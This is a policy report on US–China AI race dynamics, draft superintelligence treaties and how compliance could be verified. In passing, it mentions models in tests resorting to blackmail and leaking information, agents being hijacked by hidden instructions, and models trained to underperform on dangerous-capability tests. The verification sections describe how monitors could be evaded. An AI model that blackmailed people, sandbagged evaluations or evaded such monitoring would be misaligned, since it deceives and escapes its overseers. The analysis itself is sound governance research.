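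Public information about capabilities can be safer than private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 50% when teams know no capabilities, including their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended this model by adding luck to a race between two states. A race is more "decisive" if a small lead is more likely to bring victory. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, learning that a rival is far away reduces competition, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

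Two Cold War cases illustrate these effects. In the late 1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviets had four. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed the United States rather than reassuring it, because the rivals really were close. The United States launched its own first satellite only four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile case also concerns how fast the United States built weapons, which is only loose evidence about how carefully it built them.

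Neither model shows that inspections under an AI agreement would be dangerous. Both models deal with information about a rival's capability, and each player chooses its level of safety only once. An inspector could report whether a country was keeping to a limit without revealing how close it was to its rival. Petrie and colleagues propose chips designed to do this. The chips could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than a set amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount.

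Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more favourable conclusion about transparency, partly because the two companies in their model can change speed at any time. They suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. If the more capable company goes above it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

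Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An agreement between AI powers would resemble this model more than one in which each side chooses only once, because governments could respond to what they learned, provided they learned it soon enough.

### Is the race a stag hunt?

Fudenberg and Koh also show why the answer may depend on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing course. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects from the other, as in a stag hunt.

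The strongest argument that assurances can work is that a catastrophe would be shared. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the racers' own belief that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could overpower the country that built it. The military advantage would also be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when loss of control seems most likely. If this argument is right, the payoff of 5 for racing alone is too high, joint restraint is worth more than racing alone, and fear is the main reason to race. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

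*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is, because a shared loss cancels out when each player compares its options.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 before counting the danger, and that if either country races, both lose an expected 2. If the rival is already racing, the state loses 2 whatever it does, so racing still beats restraint by 2. But if the rival restrains itself, the state can avoid the loss by doing the same. Racing alone is then worth 3, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. The risk of a shared catastrophe therefore gives a state no reason to stop while its rival races, but it can help keep both stopped. To choose restraint, the state would again have to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will restrain itself.

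Supporters of a secure lead think the prize is too large for binding assurances to work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The Manhattan Trap* quotes, expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. That would raise the payoff for racing alone and greatly reduce the payoff for restraining alone. If a country that restrained alone lost its independence for good, its payoff might be −10. Even if the payoff for racing alone stayed at 3, the country would then have to be about 92% sure that its rival would also show restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

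A lead can also give the leader time to work on safety. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. In Gan's example, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months reduces the risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a joint pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27%.

However, those figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes. If each country has to go through the dangerous stage itself, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. The leader would then need its rival to become safer, not just stay behind. The American lead over China may also be too small to provide much safety. Finke puts it at about seven months, and trying to widen it might provoke the attack that the leader fears. Mazarr doubts that AI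 will produce a sudden decisive advantage. He expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, which would make racing alone less rewarding.

The size of the prize matters among companies too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers that finish the final stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Most of the difference in risk comes from competition for commercial leadership, although the share depends on the assumptions. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing discoveries could therefore reduce the incentive to race alone without any punishment, but rivals outside the agreement would also learn from them.

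Other critics dispute the payoff of 4 for joint restraint. Advanced AI might bring large and lasting economic growth, and Finke acknowledges that broad restrictions would forgo some of its benefits. If these losses reduced the payoff to 2.5, a state would do better by racing alone for 3, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. To address this, Finke proposes a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely continue. But companies that expected the limits to end might spend that period preparing to race.

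Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already dominate the industry. An agreement like Belfield's, which controls who may buy advanced chips, could keep out new competitors and poorer countries. This could make the agreement more stable, because its members would share a protected market and have more to lose if the agreement collapsed. But it would harm outsiders, whose payoffs aren't included in a game between two leading powers.

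The formal models can't settle which of these positions is right, because their payoffs are assumptions. A government that believes it is in a stag hunt still has to allow for a rival that assigns victory a payoff of 5, so the agreement would need penalties even if most of its members were honest.

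## What would the draft AI treaties bind states to?

Researchers have drafted several treaties to restrain frontier AI, but no government has adopted one. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but lets people keep using existing AI. The researchers concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to this, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

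### Limits on training, chips and research

The MIRI draft limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and anyone could carry out smaller ones freely. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Governments can't take back the many models that developers have already released for download, but they can forbid large improvements to them.

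These limits are low. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 20 times the proposed maximum to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They prefer a cautious limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Members would also have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Members would update a register of their clusters every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and let inspectors track new chips from the factory. The 16-chip cut-off fits the training limits because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.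 A small undeclared cluster would therefore be impractical for training a forbidden model.

More unusually, the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The draft includes these restrictions because the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission to train it.

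Each member would have to stop its citizens from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The United States has done something similar with nuclear secrets since 1946, but its courts have never settled whether the government may automatically classify ideas private citizens come up with. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb came close to settling the question, but the government dropped it.

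The MIRI draft also depends on existing models being poor AI researchers. In August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that these models could contribute much. By late 2026, Anthropic had adopted a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one, which suggests that such help had become valuable. A limit on training would not stop a state from using its existing models to develop better algorithms. The research ban would forbid this, but checking what a running model is doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

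### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would initially be its only members, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and propose rule changes, which either country could veto. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the limits on training, chip clusters or research for up to 30 days without waiting for the Council.

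Other countries would have much less say. A French company would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to carry out a training run of 10²³ FLOP. The Council could also amend the treaty for all members, whereas treaty amendments usually bind only the states that accept them. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence and because non-members would generally be unable to buy AI chips.

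Under the consultation clause, a member accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the complaint remained unresolved, the Council could call for documents, hold closed technical meetings or order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which could include military force.

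The procedure would work best against a member outside the Council. If the United States accused China, China could veto both the inspection and the finding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on each superpower's own intelligence services to make up for this weakness. Their consultation clause would therefore give the United States and China a prompt answer but no way to settle whether it was true, much as the Standing Consultative Commission did for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

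Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would remove the veto. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The council would have 15 seats, with five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among elected countries. A simple majority could order an inspection. This offers more protection to smaller countries and more assurance that someone will investigate a superpower. But the United States and China would have to let other governments outvote them on inspections of their own military sites, which makes either less likely to sign.

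Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their treaty, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two powers declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin sharing information.
2. They open secure channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about their most powerful systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
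3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
6. They build it under continued safeguards.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure. The first two stages require little of governments, so they could begin before they are ready to stop development. But Scher and colleagues also argue that members must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and the 1991 nuclear treaty START took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

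### Which assurances the drafts provide

Two earlier proposals are less elaborate. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have members ban training above an agreed amount of compute and negotiate an enforcement agency later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development above a threshold could continue, subject to audits, but a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. A government would give up less under the conditional treaty than under an outright ban, but it would also get less assurance, because its rival could keep advancing until the institutes ordered a pause.

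The table compares the main provisions of the three drafts with the four assurances that a rival might need.

| Draft | No secret racing | No coercive use of a lead | No attack on compliant facilities | Help in an incident or against a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | A compute cap and protection for whistleblowers | A general commitment to avoid an arms race | None | Emergency plans, tested in advance |
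| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits of models, security and management | None | None | Power to pause development, but no duty to help |
| Scher and colleagues | Registers, inspections and protection for whistleblowers | None in the treaty; a pledge on cyberattacks in the first stage | Implied only | A duty to assist or not impede action against non-members |

The drafts focus on secret racing and largely neglect the other fears. The MIRI draft would stop the leading state from extending its lead by training larger models, but would not take away its existing lead. A state could keep running every model it trained before the treaty, however large, while its rival could no longer train one to match. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Chinese negotiators might instead see a treaty that preserved that lead and contained no general ban on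 using existing models for military or coercive purposes.

Belfield's plan makes this problem worse. He proposes an international agency, controls on chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies pool their frontier training. Agreements with adversaries come only in the project's fifth and final phase, so China would have to watch its rivals build a lead together until then.

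None of the three drafts expressly bars states from attacking compliant facilities. The omission is most serious in the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues want chips kept in declared facilities partly so that other states can disable them if necessary. A government that registered its data centres would be giving its rivals a list of targets. The draft requires credible evidence of a breach before anyone uses force, but the attacker is the first to judge that evidence. India and Pakistan's agreement on nuclear installations shows that states can pair such a list with a promise not to attack the sites.

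The drafts also require little help from states. Under the MIRI draft, members must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against non-members, so a state could comply by doing nothing. Members would also have no specific duty to help a country whose own AI system had escaped control. Miotti and Wasil's older proposal comes closer to assuring such help, because governments would at least have emergency plans to carry out together.

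### How the promises could end

A promise of restraint gives a state little security if a rival can lawfully withdraw from it at short notice. Finke surveyed how eight treaty regimes handle withdrawal.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
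| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though others dispute its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone treaties (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | Nobody |
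| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

In several of these treaties, a state may leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. None of the eight contains a test for deciding when its restrictions have achieved their purpose. The lack of such a test matters more for a pause in AI, which most of its supporters want to end eventually, than for restrictions on nuclear weapons, which will always be dangerous.

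Finke finds problems with every candidate test for when to lift the restrictions. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause an incident. They could follow a council of experts, but governments might weigh unemployment against human extinction differently from the council. They could also require a model that testers can't trick into producing harmful answers, but in one public challenge, several testers beat a system's safeguards on all ten test cases within five days.

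Finke therefore recommends a temporary agreement. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, and the members would have to approve them. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. An impatient state would have an advantage, because it could block both the conditions and the extension and wait for the limits to expire.

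Unlike Finke's version, the MIRI draft lasts indefinitely, and relaxing it permanently requires the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including several years of successful safety research, but leave them out of the treaty's text. A Chinese government that was behind in AI might reasonably fear a permanent freeze, and an American government might fear that China would keep vetoing any relaxation. Finke's version offers more assurance that the restrictions will end, but less that they will last.

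### Would four months' notice be enough?

Finke based the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that a member could leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that was building one. Most of the 86 international agreements in one survey had longer notice periods, with four months at the 28th percentile.

This calculation protects the member that wants to leave. The members that stay would prefer a longer warning, especially because the limit on training that Finke assumes wouldn't stop a member from building data centres and filling them with chips before it gave notice. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 100,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the maximum in the MIRI draft, in about 12 days.

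If a state gave notice to withdraw, the risk to the others would depend on which models and chips they had kept. A rival with similar models and idle chips could give its own notice the next day and be free to race one day after the first state. A rival that had let its data centres run down would have to rebuild them. The record for building one is four months, and the shortest planned construction time for a very large site is 12 months. A country seven months behind the leader, as Finke estimates China to be, couldn't catch up during the notice period without breaking the agreement. A country with no frontier AI of its own could only try to persuade the departing government to stay.

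Four months is therefore enough only for members that could restart almost immediately. This gives every member a reason to keep its chips and engineers ready, which also shortens the breakout time for anyone who cheats.

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. The other members would be far safer if it complied, but a superpower that left because it thought its survival was at stake would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea showed how little a notice period can constrain a determined government. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

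Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up. That would remove the lawful route to a sudden race, but governments might then refuse to sign, or break the agreement when they wanted to leave. A smaller step would be to require consultation as soon as a state gave notice of withdrawal. This couldn't stop the state from leaving, but the other members might learn what had alarmed it in time to address it.

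### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

All of these drafts depend on governments to comply. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building some of that compliance into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own once instructed. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deployed it unless an instruction or a planned action would breach a designated treaty. If two countries had agreed not to attack each other's power grids and an official in one told an agent to break into the other's grid, the agent would check the task against the treaty's text and refuse.

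The proposal addresses a problem that ordinary treaties didn't have. A loyal AI agent with no respect for law might breach a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government. The victim couldn't easily tell this from a deliberate attack. Officials could also exploit this confusion by giving vague instructions and denying responsibility for the result. Human staff sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but in experiments cited in the article, AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

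A government that deployed only treaty-following agents could reassure its rivals on both points. It might also need to admit fewer inspectors, since the limits would be built into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends that international law treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that the state couldn't disown a breach. Such agents could also support promises that the draft treaties neglect, such as a pledge not to use a lead in AI for coercion.

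One difficulty is that treaties can be read in different ways. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty must be interpreted in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its purpose. Lawyers applying these rules often disagree, and a government could train its AI agents to prefer readings that suit it. The article suggests that states could write special rules of interpretation for agents or set up a body to settle disputes. Neither would help much with clauses that leave the choice to each government. NATO's Article 5, for example, lets each member decide what action is necessary, so an agent asked to send only medical supplies to an ally under attack would find it hard to call this a breach.

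The agent would also depend on its government for the facts. An agent asked to design the Krasnoyarsk radar would have had to judge whether the radar was meant to track satellites or missiles. The Soviet government could have told it that the radar was for satellites, or divided the work so that no single agent saw the whole plan.

Tampering could come from outsiders or from the government itself. Attackers can already hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. In tests, leading models have also resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information, sometimes after direct orders not to. Developers therefore can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow a rule. A government that decided to break its promise could retrain or replace its agents. In Fearon's terms, treaty-following agents would tie its hands only if replacing them were slow, costly or easy for others to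 notice.

Proving compliance may be the hardest problem. A rival would need to know that the agents in use were the ones it had examined, that nobody had altered them since, and that no other agents or people were doing the forbidden work. Establishing this could require the same intrusive access that the proposal is meant to reduce. The article also concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private actors' agents for later. Companies do most frontier AI development, so a treaty that limited training would still need some other way to control them.

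## Could states check that a rival is keeping an AI agreement?

A breach of an AI agreement may stay hidden inside a data centre. By contrast, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was plain to see, and the uncertainty was about who would help.

Baker and colleagues ask whether one state could verify that another is following rules on large-scale AI work, even if the other is determined to cheat. They divide the task into four checks. Inspectors must establish that the state did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that no undeclared work is happening in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will choose the one that is easiest to beat.

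The opponent in these studies is a government with plenty of money, spies and engineers. A domestic regulator can often rely on a chip designer or a cloud company to expose a dishonest customer, but in a rival state all three may be working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals for inspectors facing such an opponent: locating the country's AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and making sure that test results belong to the model in use.

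Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four checks on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | How a state could evade it | What secrets it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models on the chip | Exploit a design flaw, or plant one during manufacture | Few, if the encryption holds | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
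| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Hide messages in permitted traffic | Code and data, unless the device passes on only summaries | Needs development, and new hardware in its strongest form |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Make secret work look like declared work | Few directly, but inspectors must also rerun declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Use a small, loyal team | Anything employees reveal beyond the agreed subject | Could start soon |
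| Interviews | Employees' answers and contradictions | Choose staff who lie well | Anything employees let slip | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers and human sources | Use counter-intelligence | Whatever the spies can find | Already in use |

### What chips, cables and power meters can show

Security features inside a chip give the closest view of how the chip is used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted so that an agreed program can use it but no one can read it. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run private safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit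 OpenMined.

The weakness is that inspectors would rely on chips that the other state owns and may have designed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues doubted that current or next-generation chips would withstand a serious attack. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the silicon. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

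Network taps avoid this problem by copying data from the cables. Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of the traffic between chips and comparing it with the declared work. To see all of this traffic, engineers would have to redesign components that manufacturers often package with the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world.

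The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

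Neither state has to trust the other's electronics. Each can check the device through optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre and contain no processor. Both states also contribute to the random numbers the device uses to overwrite places in the traffic where someone could hide a message.

An operator could still hide information in the answers that an AI model gives to customers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator could also send information by faking hardware failures. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, but it could leak a page of plain text in a couple of weeks, which might be enough to describe a better training method.

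The device also can't reveal secret work inside the data centre, though it makes the results hard to get out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs testing in practice.

A power meter is much simpler, but the same number of calculations can take different amounts of energy, which could let an operator hide work from it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much an operator could hide. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, which could take an honest run between 100 and 140 joules. The operator does the work with 100 joules and uses the other 40 for secret calculations. If each secret unit takes 0.8 joules, the operator gets 50 extra units, and the total is still within the range for an honest run.

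On Nvidia's A100 chips, a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because secret work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure fell to 5.9% only when inspectors had far more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed. These results all assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. Baker helped propose power meters as part of the third layer, and his later work with Kimpson and Graham shows that the meters provide little assurance on their own.

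Scher and Thiergart prefer limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The chips could still process customers' requests, because sending text uses little data, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

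### What people can reveal

The other three layers rely on the fact that a large group is hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. A whistleblower programme would show employees some of what their employer had declared, so that they could spot a lie. It could offer rewards. It could also give every employee regular private meetings with inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to identify or silence a whistleblower.

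Interviews might also catch employees who did not intend to report anything, because their stories may not match. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence of violations without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But such evidence may not convince other governments, as British doubts about the Krasnoyarsk radar showed.

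A government can evade all three layers by using a few trusted people and watching them closely. This will become easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering, since a secret project would then need fewer people. It would probably still need some to build and maintain the data centres.

### Chips that could prove or enforce compliance

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add two parts to an AI chip. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the first part, a guarantee processor, which could read them and sign claims about them. The second part, a sealed enclosure, would protect both the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign claims that a rival would believe. Manufacturers could also design the device to destroy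 the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The verification-only version of the guarantee processor supplies evidence but doesn't restrict what the owner can run. A government could use it to prove roughly where its chips are, or that a model has passed an agreed test. The rule-enforcing version blocks forbidden work. It might require a valid licence for very large jobs, or halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The owner might also have to install updated software every three months to keep the chip working.

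Enforcement would make hidden chips less of a threat, because a chip that needs a licence is of little use in a secret data centre. But a foreign government that controlled the licences could shut down much of a country's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the owner's side issues the licences and the rival can see them but not refuse them. The United States and China would probably find that easier to accept than a shared off-switch.

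Both versions depend on hardware that neither side has secretly altered. Petrie and colleagues want a public design and a supply chain that all parties can monitor. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. They designed their network device partly to avoid this problem.

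Even a perfectly secure device could certify a misleading result. A developer might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the device would accurately record the low score. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the device in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early ones may have weaker security. Funding has been modest. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million for research on the idea in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million was expected for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the two years' total would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips at $30,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)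 still describes the technology as "unevenly mature in practice".

### How much would a state have to reveal?

Giving inspectors more access also gives them more opportunity to steal secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. In AI, the most valuable secrets are the trained models and the methods for making them. A list of data centres is less sensitive, though it could help a rival choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

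For more sensitive material, Baker and colleagues describe a computing centre that both sides would guard. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the doors and cables and search the operators as they left, so that almost no information except the verdict could leave. A neutral agency might be less tempted than a rival government to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

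Physical access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. Chips could instead prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but this would require better protection against tampering. Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart review need years of development, so an agreement signed soon would have to expose more sensitive information than a later one. Governments that value their secrets therefore have a reason to fund this research now.

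### Finding hidden data centres

Monitoring declared chips won't reveal an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden sites will be the first check to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't rule out that a state could hide as many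 as 100,000 chips at a disguised site.

Hidden chips matter more when an agreement sets a lower compute limit. At the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, and a container of 100 would do so in about four months. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the 10,000 chips would need more than three years to exceed.

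Tracking chips may be easier than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to follow. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but would still miss about a million. Those chips may belong to different owners, but a hundredth of them would be enough for the 10,000-chip site in the example.

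Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator could train a model across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Whistleblowers could still help, because a network of small sites would probably involve many people.

### What happens when layers are combined?

Suppose network taps have a 50% chance of catching a breach, whistleblowers 40% and power meters 30%. If the three work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, which leaves a 79% chance that at least one catches it.

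The three layers may not be independent. For example, moving the work to a secret site with a small, loyal staff might defeat all of them. If whistleblowers and power meters catch only breaches that the taps would have caught anyway, the combined chance of detection is just 50%, which may be too low to deter a state from cheating.

Layers can also strengthen one another. A government needs engineers to disable a network tap, and any of them might reveal it. If one layer tends to succeed where the others fail, the combined figure could exceed 79%. This is a reason to combine devices with whistleblowers and intelligence, rather than add another device that the same engineers could disable.

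More layers also bring more false alarms. If each of three independent layers has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach in a given year, there is a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. A government that has answered several groundless accusations may be less willing to admit inspectors the next time.

The combined figure of 79% also applies only to declared sites, where all three layers operate. If a violator uses a hidden data centre that only intelligence agencies could find, and they have a 30% chance of finding it, the total chance of detection is also 30%.

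### Finding a breach in time

Inspectors must find a breach early enough in the breakout time for governments to judge the evidence and restart their own programmes. In Gan's example, the breakout time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over a two-year pause.

This would weaken the three layers even if nobody tampered with them. Suppose they have a 79% chance of detecting a breach within 12 months, and that their chance of detecting a still-undetected breach is constant from month to month. Their chance of detecting it within 5.7 months is then only 53%. To get back to 79%, they would have to detect breaches about twice as fast.

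If the follower in Gan's example had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months from the start of the pause to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Better algorithms have a similar effect to extra chips. At the rate of improvement assumed in the MIRI draft, a model that takes 10,000 hidden chips to train today could be trained in the same time with about 1,100 two years from now, and satellites would probably miss them. The draft's research ban could slow this trend, but a new algorithm leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organisations that do high-risk research.

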